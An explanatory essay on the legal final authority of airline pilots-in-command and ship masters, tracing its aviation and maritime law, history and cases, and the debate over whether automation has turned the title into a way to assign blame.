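# The final authority of the pilot-in-command and the ship's master under automation

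## What final authority means in law and where it came from

Every airliner and merchant ship has one person in legal command. On an aircraft, this is the pilot-in-command, whom the airline designates for the flight and who remains in command even while a colleague handles the controls. On a ship, it is the master, commonly called the captain. "Commander" here means either one. The commander makes the final decision on the safety of the craft, a power that aviation lawyers call final authority and maritime lawyers call overriding authority.

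The doctrine of final authority is much older than automation. Computers now steer airliners for most of a flight and can keep a ship on a planned track. In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships that can operate to some degree without people. Some hold that the commander's authority is still real and should stay with a person in command. Others think it has become mainly a way to assign blame. A third group would give it to the operating company, meaning the airline, drone firm or ship manager that runs the craft and hires the commander.

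### Authority, responsibility and liability

Much of the argument depends on three terms that people tend to confuse. Authority is the legal power to decide. Responsibility is the legal duty to see that the craft operates safely. Liability is the legal consequence of breaching that duty, which can be damages, criminal punishment or the loss of a licence.

All three can fall on the same person, but they need not. The Salvage Convention of 1989, whose articles on the master appear in the annex to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024, LEG 112/9), provides two examples. A master whose ship is in danger has the authority to sign a contract with a salvage firm on the owner's behalf, but if the owner then refuses to pay, the owner is in breach. The convention also requires every master to help a person in danger of being lost at sea, so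 far as this brings no serious danger to the ship, but if the master sails past, the owner "shall incur no liability". Saying that "the captain is responsible" therefore leaves open whether the captain was free to decide and who pays.

### The rules for aircraft

The basic text is *Annex 2* (2024), the rules of the air that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, issues to its member States. Paragraph 2.3.1 makes the pilot-in-command responsible for operating the aircraft by the rules, "whether manipulating the controls or not", and allows departures from them only where "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". Paragraph 2.4, a single sentence, separately gives the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". Neither paragraph covers liability, which national law and other treaties deal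 with.

These rules apply without exception over the high seas, but over a State's territory any conflicting local rule overrides them. ICAO adopted the first edition of the annex in April 1948 and has amended it dozens of times, but both paragraphs read the same today as in *Annex 2 — Rules of the Air* (ICAO, 2005).

The American version is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3). The current text, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, puts duty and power in one sentence, saying that the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as ..." the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the code "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must then send a written report if the head of the Federal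 Aviation Administration asks for one. This emergency clause lifts only the operating rules in that part and gives the pilot no immunity from lawsuits.

For domestic airline flights, section 121.533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the pilot in command "full control and authority" over the other crew members and their duties. This includes duties that the pilot holds no certificate to perform.

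A commander in the air also has something close to police powers under the *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed On Board Aircraft* (1963), usually known as the Tokyo Convention. The convention also obliges States to return control of an aircraft to its lawful commander. Articles 5 to 10, which Britain reprinted in *The Extradition (Tokyo Convention) Order 1997* (1997), set out the commander's powers. A commander with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or is about to commit an offence on board may impose "reasonable measures including restraint" to protect the aircraft or keep good order. The commander can order the crew to help but can only ask the passengers. After landing, the commander may put the person off the aircraft or, for what the commander considers a serious offence, deliver the person to the local authorities. The powers begin when the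 external doors close after boarding and end when one opens for people to get off, and they apply mainly to flights with some international element. ICAO member States later replaced the article on restraint by protocol but kept the power in almost the same words.

Article 10 of the convention gives unusual protection from liability. No commander, crew member, passenger, owner or operator can "be held responsible in any proceeding" for how they treated the restrained person, so long as they acted in accordance with the convention. Annex 2 and section 91.3 give a pilot no similar protection for a decision about where or how to fly.

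### The rules for ships

The law is more scattered at sea, and the list that the IMO secretariat compiled for LEG 112/9 runs to five appendices. Three provisions matter most.

Article 94(4)(b) of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires the flag State, the country that registers the ship, to ensure that every ship is in the charge of a master and officers with "appropriate qualifications". It does not define the master's powers. Article 94(4)(a) requires suitable charts and instruments to be "on board", but (b) does not specify where the master must be. This omission began to matter once the International Maritime Organization (IMO) took up the question of ships commanded from shore.

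Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, protects the master's decisions. The owner, the charterer who hires the ship, the operating company "or any other person" must not "prevent or restrict" the master from taking or carrying out a decision that the master, using "professional judgement", considers necessary to protect life at sea and the marine environment. This wording makes the master's own judgement the test, so an owner cannot block a decision to heave to in a storm merely because another competent captain would have carried on. A related provision on security, regulation XI-2/8, lets the master refuse cargo or turn people away, and requires the master to put safety first where safety and security requirements conflict. Annex 2 does not contain a similar prohibition on airlines interfering with the pilot-in-command's decisions.

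The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which is mandatory under SOLAS, requires every operating company to have a safety management system, a set of written procedures that the flag State or a body acting for it checks before certifying the ship. Under section 5.2, the company should state in that system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on safety and pollution prevention, and may ask the company for help. IMO's earlier guidelines, *Resolution A.647(16)* (1989), described the master as having "the overriding responsibility for the safe operation of the ship". Section 5.2 refers to authority as well as responsibility and calls for the company to state both in writing. An auditor or a court can then compare what the company wrote with what it did, although the written statement does not by itself free a master from commercial pressure.

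In May 2024, a joint working group of three IMO committees agreed that a master may delegate certain tasks and functions, but that the overriding authority and responsibility "cannot be delegated".

As written, the pilot's power looks wider than the master's. Paragraph 2.4 of Annex 2 covers the disposition of the aircraft in general, while the maritime provisions cover only safety and the environment. A shipowner may still choose the cargo, the port and the speed, unless the choice becomes a matter of safety. The master's power is narrower because of the history of the office.

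### From the Rolls of Oléron to the airline captain

The medieval master did not have final authority over when to sail. The best-known early source is the Rolls of Oléron, a collection of sea judgments named after an island off western France. Trans-Lex, an online library of commercial law, dates the original version to about 1200, while *Conflicts in 13th Century Maritime Law* dates it only to before 1286 and links it to the wine trade from Bordeaux and La Rochelle.

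Article II, in the English translation in Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *The Rolls of Oleron*, concerns a ship waiting in port for a wind. The master must ask the crew, "What think you of this wind?", and follow the majority. If he sails against their advice and the ship is lost, he must make good its value. (The summary in Trans-Lex is milder on the master and makes him pay only if he failed to ask.)

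In a storm the master had more power. If he needed to lighten the ship, he had to tell any merchants on board, but he could throw part of the cargo overboard even if they forbade it. On arrival he and a third of his crew had to swear that they had done it only to save the ship and the rest of the cargo. This resembles the American emergency clause, with an oath in place of the written report. The master also kept the peace among his crew as "their judge at sea", but within limits. A sailor had to bear the master's first blow but could defend himself against the next. A pilot whose ignorance lost the ship could be beheaded if he could not pay for the damage.

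The master was also a trader. According to *The World of the Medieval Shipmaster* (2009), a master who ran out of money while weather held him in port could send home for more, or sell enough cargo to feed the crew or repair the ship. He paid the merchants for that cargo at the end of the voyage, at the price the rest had fetched. He could pledge the ship's equipment for a loan if the crew agreed, but he needed the owners' authority to sell the ship.

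By the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries the crew no longer had a vote. Owners could be out of contact with a ship on an ocean passage for months, so they gave the master wide freedom to find cargoes, agree freight rates and borrow against the ship, and the law gave him strong disciplinary powers over the crew. People who call a captain "master under God" usually have this kind of master in mind.

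The telegraph took away much of the master's commercial role. The first lasting transatlantic cable opened in 1866, and as cables reached the main trading ports, owners and brokers could arrange the next cargo themselves and have orders waiting when the ship came in. Radio later let them send orders to ships at sea. The master still judged the weather, the ship and the danger on the spot, which nobody ashore could do. SOLAS and the ISM Code protect roughly this part of the master's authority. The power to sign a salvage contract survives from the older, broader role.

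Aviation developed after this change and modelled its captain on the ship's captain, but without the trading powers. Airlines borrowed the titles of captain and first officer, and in the 1930s Pan American Airways dressed its flying-boat crews in naval style. *Who's the Boss*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), likens the "sweeping command authority" under section 91.3 to that of ship captains in the days of sail. A comparison in a pilots' magazine is weak evidence of what the drafters of 1948 intended. Annex 2 provides better evidence that aviation borrowed from shipping, at least for the traffic rules. An aircraft gives way to converging traffic on its right, as a power-driven ship does, and the annex included guidance on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea until ICAO amended it in 1967.

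### Where the authority stops

Commanders with final authority still face limits on where they may go. A pilot needs a clearance from air traffic control before flying in controlled airspace. Under the rules in ICAO's annex, a pilot-in-command who finds the clearance unsatisfactory may ask for another and will get it "if practicable". Otherwise the pilot must keep to the flight plan as cleared, except in an emergency that demands immediate action. In that case the pilot acts first, then tells the controllers as soon as circumstances permit what happened and that it was done under emergency authority. The pilot-in-command keeps the duty to avoid a collision even when flying under a clearance, since "nothing in these rules shall relieve" the pilot of it.

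A ship's master faces similar limits at the coast. Under the SOLAS provisions in the IMO list, a master must comply with ship reporting systems, and officers of a port State may check a visiting ship where they have clear grounds to think the master or crew do not know essential safety procedures. On security grounds, a port State can inspect a ship in its waters, send it to a particular place or refuse it entry, though the master may withdraw the intention to enter. Coastal States have less power over a ship that is only passing through. Under article 27 of UNCLOS, they should not arrest anyone on board for a crime committed during the passage, apart from listed exceptions such as a crime whose consequences extend to the coastal State. The master of a ship in distress may also requisition ships that answer the alert, and their masters must comply.

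All these powers restrict what a commander may do with the craft, but none of them puts someone else in command. The harbour pilot, a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through difficult waters, is a harder case because the pilot is on the bridge and often gives the helm orders. IMO's *Resolution A.285 (VIII)* (1973) sets out the general rule that the pilot's presence "does not relieve the master or officer in charge of the watch" of their duties for the safety of the ship. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping (Training, Certification and Safe Manning) Regulations, 2021* use nearly the same words. In law the pilot normally advises, and the master may overrule the advice. According to shipinspection.eu's *What is a pilot's legal status in relation to the master*, the traditional entry in the bridge record is "To Master's Orders and Pilot's Advice".

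The Panama Canal is the standard exception. Under article 92 of the canal's navigation regulation, as Maritime Professional (2013) reported it, the assigned pilot "shall have control of the navigation and movement" of the vessel. The Panama Canal Authority had issued a reminder because several masters were reluctant to let trainee pilots manoeuvre their ships, even under a qualified canal pilot. Article 2 of the Authority's *Agreement No. 360* (2019) makes it "exclusively responsible for the control of marine traffic" in canal waters and requires vessels to follow its orders. The canal shows that a State can transfer control of a ship's movement from the master to another person on the same bridge, for a stretch of water, without stopping commerce.

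### What the machines do

An autopilot is a feedback loop. The pilot selects a target, such as a heading of 270 degrees or a height of 10,000 metres. Sensors measure the aircraft's actual heading or height, and a computer moves the control surfaces many times a second to reduce the difference. A ship's autopilot does the same with a compass and a rudder. A basic autopilot does not choose where to go or check whether the selected heading leads into a mountain. The commander can disconnect it and steer by hand.

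A flight management system, which works one level above the autopilot, is a computer with a stored database of waypoints, air routes and airport procedures. Before departure the crew enter the route, the aircraft's weight, the cruising level and the forecast winds, and the computer calculates the path over the ground, the climb and descent, the speeds and the fuel left at each point. In flight it estimates the aircraft's position from satellites, radio beacons and inertial sensors, which track movement from inside the aircraft. Once the crew connect it, it sends the autopilot and automatic throttle the targets a pilot would otherwise dial in. The aircraft may then turn because of an entry someone made hours earlier, or because of a calculation that nobody in the cockpit has done.

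On a ship the nearest equivalent is the integrated bridge, which links electronic charts, radar, position sensors and steering. An officer draws the route on the chart as a chain of waypoints. The system uses the ship's measured position to calculate how far it has drifted from the route, then applies enough rudder to bring it back, allowing for wind and current. It can begin the turn at each waypoint by itself or after an officer confirms it. The same screens show other ships, and alarms warn of shallow water, close traffic or departure from the route. The officer on watch mostly supervises the system, using a display that is only as accurate as its sensors.

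Nobody drafted the rules on command with a machine decision-maker in mind, and the equipment mentioned in them serves to inform a person. Annex 2 leaves the pilot responsible for the manoeuvre when an airborne collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. SOLAS requires passenger ships to carry a "decision support system" to help a person decide what to do in an emergency. Even ICAO's new standards for international drone flights, which become applicable from 26 November 2026 according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, are for aircraft that a human pilot flies from a remote station.

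Some of the old wording covers automation quite well. A pilot-in-command who is responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not" is responsible while the autopilot flies, although the phrase applies just as naturally to a captain whose co-pilot has the controls. The maritime prohibition is harder to apply. Regulation V/34-1 forbids the owner, the charterer, the company and "any other person" to restrict the master's decision, but a computer that blocks the master's command is none of these. Some airliners have envelope protection, flight-control software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of angle, speed and load by blocking or resisting the pilot's input, and a ship's builder could install something comparable. A lawyer might argue that the prohibition applies to the company that bought the computer or set its limits, but the regulation does not address this.

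## The case that the authority is real and should stay with a person in command

Pilots and masters defend the doctrine mainly through their associations. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which represents pilots worldwide, says in its command training material that an airline captain has "final authority and final responsibility" for a flight.

Commanders use this power on ordinary days as well as in emergencies. The pilot-in-command sets the final fuel load, as ICAO (2025) notes in a report on aviation and the environment, and may take more than the planned minimum. In Europe the commander can also lengthen or shorten the crew's working day. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions across Europe, wants commanders to ask every crew member about tiredness first, but its *Commander's Discretion* says the decision lies "exclusively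 with the commander alone" and that managers should not retaliate.

In April 2026 IFALPA applied the same idea to war zones. Its *Human Performance Impacts of Civil Aviation Operations in Conflict Zones* urges airlines to treat a commander's refusal to fly over such a zone as final. The federation also wants to keep bonuses, career penalties and commercial pressure out of the decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Airline Pilots Must Be Given Final Say on Flying in War Zones* (2026).

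Advocates for ship's masters add that the commander must be on board. *MASS*, an article from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, argues that any ship carrying people must carry a master with "overriding decision-making authority", unless the coastal State and the flag State both exempt it. The article says data links are unreliable and costly, and infers that a ship without a master on board would for now be less safe than a conventional one.

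The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA) and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), to which the officers' union Nautilus International belongs, have also taken up the question at IMO. In March 2025 both, together with the Nautical Institute and four governments, put their names to Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission on the code for autonomous ships.

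The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American pilots' union, makes the boldest claim in *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe*, that no computer or remote pilot can match the "training, dedication, and instincts" of a crew on board. ALPA asserts this without comparing crews with computers.

### Billings's argument

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, made a fuller argument in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He starts from the premise that a human will continue to bear ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. American regulations give the pilot-in-command almost unlimited authority so that he or she can carry that responsibility. He concludes that the human must be in command.

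The other principles follow from this. To stay in command, a person needs an active role, either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that do. That role requires a continuing flow of information about the flight. Computers fail in unexpected ways at unexpected times, so the commander must also be able to monitor them. Monitoring means comparing what the machine does with what it normally does, which works only if the machine behaves predictably.

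Billings wanted the crew and the computer to monitor each other, because humans fail too. The crew also needs to know what the computer is set to do, and the computer needs the crew's plan. A descent looks the same on the instruments whether the crew chose it or mistyped a number, so a computer without that plan cannot detect the mistake.

The argument holds if its premise does, but Billings calls that premise axiomatic and does not defend it. A State that moved responsibility to the operating company would remove his reason for putting the pilot in command. The reasoning also works in reverse, because it is hard to justify holding a pilot responsible who lacks the information to command. Critics who call the commander a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a machine fails, could accept all of Billings's principles.

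Billings saw value in automation. He considered human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents, and he credited ground proximity warning systems, which American airliners had carried since 1975, with sharply reducing crashes in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground. Those systems detected the danger better than the crew did, but they only warned the pilot, who still had to pull up.

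### Failures that no designer foresaw

Billings also argued for keeping a human in a system that could already do most of the flying, because weather is never fully predictable and aircraft sometimes break in ways nobody planned for. One of his examples was the United Airlines DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. Its tail engine had burst and cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no working flight controls. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

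Billings thought humans could cope with situations that no checklist covered because they pick out faint signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with past experience. He thought computers could do these things only in narrow, well-understood domains, which was a reasonable judgement in 1991 but is a poor description of computers in 2026.

After Sioux City, NASA engineers wrote software that steered by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 they used it to land an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10. Engineers can often program a computer to handle an emergency once they have seen it, so the case for a human is strongest the first time an emergency happens. Sioux City is also better evidence for a crew than for a lone commander, since the captain had three other pilots in the cockpit, including an off-duty instructor who worked the throttles.

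### One decider: US Airways 1549

Even a good crew may disagree, and some emergencies leave no time to settle the disagreement. When one person has the last word, the crew avoids a debate and everyone else knows whose decision to support.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust below 1,000 metres. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, who had flown the take-off. Skiles began the checklist for restarting the engines.

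The air traffic controller offered Sullenberger a runway at LaGuardia, and he said he could not reach it. He also declined a second runway there. He asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but when the controller arranged a runway, he said they could not make it and would be in the Hudson River. He landed on the water about three and a half minutes after the birds struck, and all 155 people on board survived.

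The US National Transportation Safety Board later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. When they turned for an airport immediately, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. In one more attempt, they waited 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened, and they did not reach the runway. The Board concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

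Final authority mattered here because the captain could refuse three runways without persuading anyone. The controller could suggest options but could not order him to take one. The simulator results give less support to the claim that a human must decide. A computer that recognised the failure and turned immediately might have reached a runway. But the simulator pilots who turned immediately still failed almost half the time, and a failed attempt in the real aircraft would have meant a crash in a crowded city.

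The captain chose to land on the river, but he did not have full control of the landing. In the last 50 feet he pulled his sidestick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The aircraft's envelope protection kept it from stalling but held the nose lower than he commanded. He had also started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, earlier than the checklist required, which helped keep the computers that provide this protection working normally.

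### Refusing an order: the *Tampa*

Commanders may also need authority to resist people who are not on board. On 26 August 2001 the Norwegian container ship *Tampa* answered a call from Australia's rescue service and picked up 438 people, most of them Afghan asylum seekers, from a sinking boat in the Indian Ocean. The master, Arne Rinnan, first headed for Indonesia. Some of the people he had rescued demanded that he go to Christmas Island, an Australian territory, and he turned round.

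Australia refused to let the ship in. The *Tampa* had a crew of 27 and far too little lifesaving equipment for everyone on board, and several of the rescued people were ill. After three days Rinnan sent a distress signal and entered Australian waters without permission. Soldiers boarded, and the government told him to take the ship back out to sea. He refused because he considered it unsafe to sail with so many people aboard. Days later an Australian naval vessel took the rescued people off, and Australia sent them on to Nauru and New Zealand.

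Rinnan's authority allowed him to keep an overloaded ship off the open ocean, even with soldiers on board, but not to land anyone. The master's final authority on safety is largely a power to refuse, and a State can still close its port. The case is also imperfect support for the doctrine, since Rinnan had changed course under pressure from the people he had rescued. Norway and the shipowner supported him in the dispute that followed, and a master whose employer sided with the government would have found it much harder to refuse.

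The affair influenced the law. In 2001 the international rules protected a master's decisions about safe navigation. In 2004 governments at IMO extended that protection to decisions about the safety of life at sea, and it is now in SOLAS regulation V/34-1. They also agreed to cooperate so that masters who rescue people can put them ashore without going far off their planned route.

### The European study of reduced crews

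The largest recent body of evidence concerns a narrower question, raised by aircraft manufacturers' proposal to leave one pilot alone at the controls for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

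The researchers went through the events of a long flight, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak, and worked out what would change with only one pilot on duty. They used published research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two sets of simulator trials. They identified three main problems:

- **Incapacitation.** In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.
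- **Cross-checking.** Pilots catch each other's slips, and the researchers found no equipment or procedure that could fully replace this.
- **Sleep inertia.** A person who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has only about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on a mask.

The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

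Some results were more favourable to the manufacturers. In an A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, which made the test easier. In the same trials, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

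Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the medical risks, add that data from today's long-haul flights with relief pilots cannot be used to predict how monotony would affect someone flying alone. Manufacturers had also given the NLR and DLR team few details of the systems they planned to install. The study therefore shows that equal safety has not been demonstrated, but it does not rule out an equally safe cockpit in the future.

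The second set of trials, in an A350 simulator in Munich, is more directly relevant to command. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) gave nine crews two emergencies each, a sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure. The captain was always the pilot resting and, after returning to the cockpit, was supposed to take no part in decisions until 15 minutes after the wake-up call.

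In 8 of the 18 runs the first officer chose to divert without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In 4 of those 8 the crew changed that decision once the captain was back on duty. One first officer had picked Lisbon, overlooking that strong winds had closed the airport, and noticed the mistake only when the two pilots went through the options together. Another first officer waited for the captain while flying on towards Iceland, away from the alternatives in Britain, although the aircraft was displaying a warning to land as soon as possible.

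"The diversion decision is not a SFO decision," one senior first officer said afterwards. Captains said they would always want to take part because they bore full responsibility for the flight. Most failed to stay out of it for the full 15 minutes. In the hydraulic emergency, six of the nine captains began helping early.

The numbers are small, and the researchers warned against drawing statistics from them. They had also deliberately made the captain the resting pilot, partly so that no captain could decide alone. Even so, the trials showed that final authority is of little practical use while the person who holds it is asleep.

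### Who is in command while the captain rests

Airlines already deal with this on long flights by carrying extra pilots. The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.A.201 In-flight relief of flight crew members*, the British copy of the European rule, allows the commander to delegate "the conduct of the flight" to another qualified commander or, above about 20,000 feet, to a pilot with an airline transport licence and the required training. A companion rule, *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander*, places the duty to act in an emergency on the commander or the pilot who has the conduct of the flight.

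On a plain reading, the sleeping captain remains the commander while someone else has the power to act. The first officers in Munich who diverted at once acted much as this arrangement requires, provided the captain had properly delegated the flight to them. The hesitation among first officers seems to have come more from cockpit hierarchy than from the law.

The European study compared crew sizes and did not test legal authority. Every crew had a pilot-in-command, and none of the trials gave final authority to a computer or the airline. A single-pilot aircraft would still have a commander with full legal authority, but nobody on board to dispute it. The evidence on cross-checking supports having a second pilot who can challenge the commander. It supports the commander's final authority only indirectly, by showing how much a flight still depends on human judgement.

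### Decisions since the study

EASA paused its research on single-pilot operations in June 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). In July, a group of US senators asked the FAA to oppose reduced crews at ICAO, as ALPA (2025) reported. By September, EASA had no timetable for changing the rules and considered flights with a single pilot throughout "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). That headline goes further than the study, which left open what better cockpits might achieve. Airbus responded that it still wanted a "well-rested and competent human pilot in command". ALPA was still campaigning against reduced crews in May 2026.

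### Do the associations just protect jobs?

The associations have an interest in the outcome, since fewer pilots per flight means fewer jobs. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* says the unions that welcomed the pause were concerned about both safety and job security. Francis's *ALPA Leads Fight Against Reduced-Crew Operations at ITF Congress* reports that ALPA took its campaign to the congress of the ITF, a federation of trade unions, which agreed to support it.

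ALPA accuses the other side of self-interest too. Its *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) describes removing a pilot as "slashing a safety net for a profit". The evidence on profit is mixed. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic gain because they assumed limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. But their report also describes the aim as reducing the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights, and the ECA argues that the whole point is to stretch those limits. If the ECA is right, airlines stand to save a lot.

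The best way to deal with the objection is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the unions' word. The NLR and DLR study provides such evidence of hazards. According to EASA's *ToR RMT.0739*, the agency opened its rulemaking task "to enable the safe implementation" of the manufacturers' idea. Its *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) records that the researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as IFALPA and the ECA. A project that began this way had no obvious reason to invent problems. ALPA's claim that no computer can match a crew has no comparable support.

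The objection is also weaker against final authority than against the campaign for two pilots. A commander's right to refuse to enter a war zone creates no extra jobs, although it gives employees more power over their employer. The demand for a master on every ship that carries people is closer to job protection, because it guarantees a post. But it also has a safety reason, which is that the link to shore may not be good enough to do without a master on board, and anyone can check whether it is.

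## The case that the title now mainly assigns blame

Billings assumed that pilots would remain responsible for safety and concluded that they must stay in command. Critics of the doctrine reply that pilots have kept the responsibility while much of the control has gone to machines. This mismatch is best known as the "moral crumple zone," the name the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019).

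Elish compares the human operator nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator can protect the system in a similar way, by taking the moral and legal blame for an accident that he or she had little power to prevent. The public then continues to see the human, rather than the technology, as the faulty part. She says this can happen unintentionally as well as on purpose. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), she used stronger language, calling pilots in this position "largely totemic humans" whose main role is to take the blame.

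### How Elish reaches the claim

The idea grew out of a history of the autopilot, Elish and Hwang's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), which describes decades of press reports that automation was about to make the pilot almost unnecessary. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic and landed under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read books. Official explanations of crashes nevertheless still centred on the pilot rather than the designers of such systems. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed after take-off in 1934, investigators gave pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank, although his supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used and the fuel gauge had not worked properly.

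Certification rules reinforced the pattern. American rules require that the pilot be able to quickly disconnect or overpower the autopilot. The guidance allows the pilot three seconds to start correcting a malfunction after recognising it in the climb, cruise or descent, and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no research behind these figures. Elish infers that an autopilot counts as having worked correctly if it hands over control with the specified warning, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

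She applies this to the Airbus A330 that Air France lost over the Atlantic in 2009, but the guidance she cites is for small aeroplanes. She also writes that in normal operation the autopilot's decisions "trump any action by the pilot", which confuses the autopilot with envelope protection.

Her other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

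Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Both the lawsuits and the press targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction. The story also broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before the experts have one. This cannot be the full explanation, since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were highly publicised and still drew attention to the manufacturer.

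Elish claims less about the law than people who borrow her phrase often suppose. She studies how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, and puts theories of legal liability outside her scope. She suggests that public perceptions can reach the courts through news coverage and accident reports, and that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. She writes that courts have consistently treated the pilot's authority as settling liability, but her earlier paper with Hwang gives a more mixed picture, since airlines were the usual defendants in the early autopilot cases. McDermid, Morgan and Porter (an engineer, a lawyer and a philosopher) distinguish a gap in moral responsibility from a gap in liability, and Elish's evidence bears mostly on moral responsibility.

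She does not want to abolish the commander either. She thinks it reasonable to hold humans to account, because a machine cannot answer to society in the same way, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's.

### Perrow on operator error

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already suggested in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) why owners prefer to blame operators. If an operator made a mistake, the owner can retrain the staff and keep the plant running, but if the plant's complexity caused the accident, another one is coming and the owner may have to shut the plant.

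Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, said the operators had failed to follow correct procedures. But in September 1977, operators at another of its reactors, near Toledo, Ohio, had also cut back the emergency cooling water during a leak. An engineer the company sent to investigate wrote a memo urging it to warn every plant with similar equipment. The memo circulated within the company, but the company did not send the warning until after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after he wrote the memo.

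Perrow called such events "normal accidents". Small failures combine in unexpected ways and spread faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Saying afterwards that the operator should have acted differently assumes knowledge that nobody had at the time. The theory fits some parts of transport better than others. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999) credits air traffic control with making its system less prone to such accidents through better organisation and technology.

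The same book describes a shipwreck that involved automatic steering. In 1967 the master of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a short cut through the Isles of Scilly, off south-west England. BP's agent had told him that if he missed the high tide at Milford Haven he would have to wait five days for another. Fishing boats delayed his last turn. When he ordered the wheel hard over, nothing happened, because he had left the steering on automatic. He switched it to manual too late, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

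Perrow rightly emphasises the commercial pressure, but this master chose the passage and went through it at full speed, and the steering was doing what he had set it to do. He could still have avoided the rocks until the last few minutes. His case is a poor example of a crumple zone, and it shows that blaming a commander is sometimes fair.

### Bainbridge on the person left over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked whether the person in charge of an automated process can do the job at all. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

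Each part of that duty is hard to perform. People cannot keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Manual skill fades without practice, yet people usually take over when something has already gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Someone stepping in also lacks the knowledge of the current state that a person who has been controlling the process would have. Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge.

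The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and the job "very boring but very responsible". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the argument and adds that a supervisor without the skills would not know what to look for.

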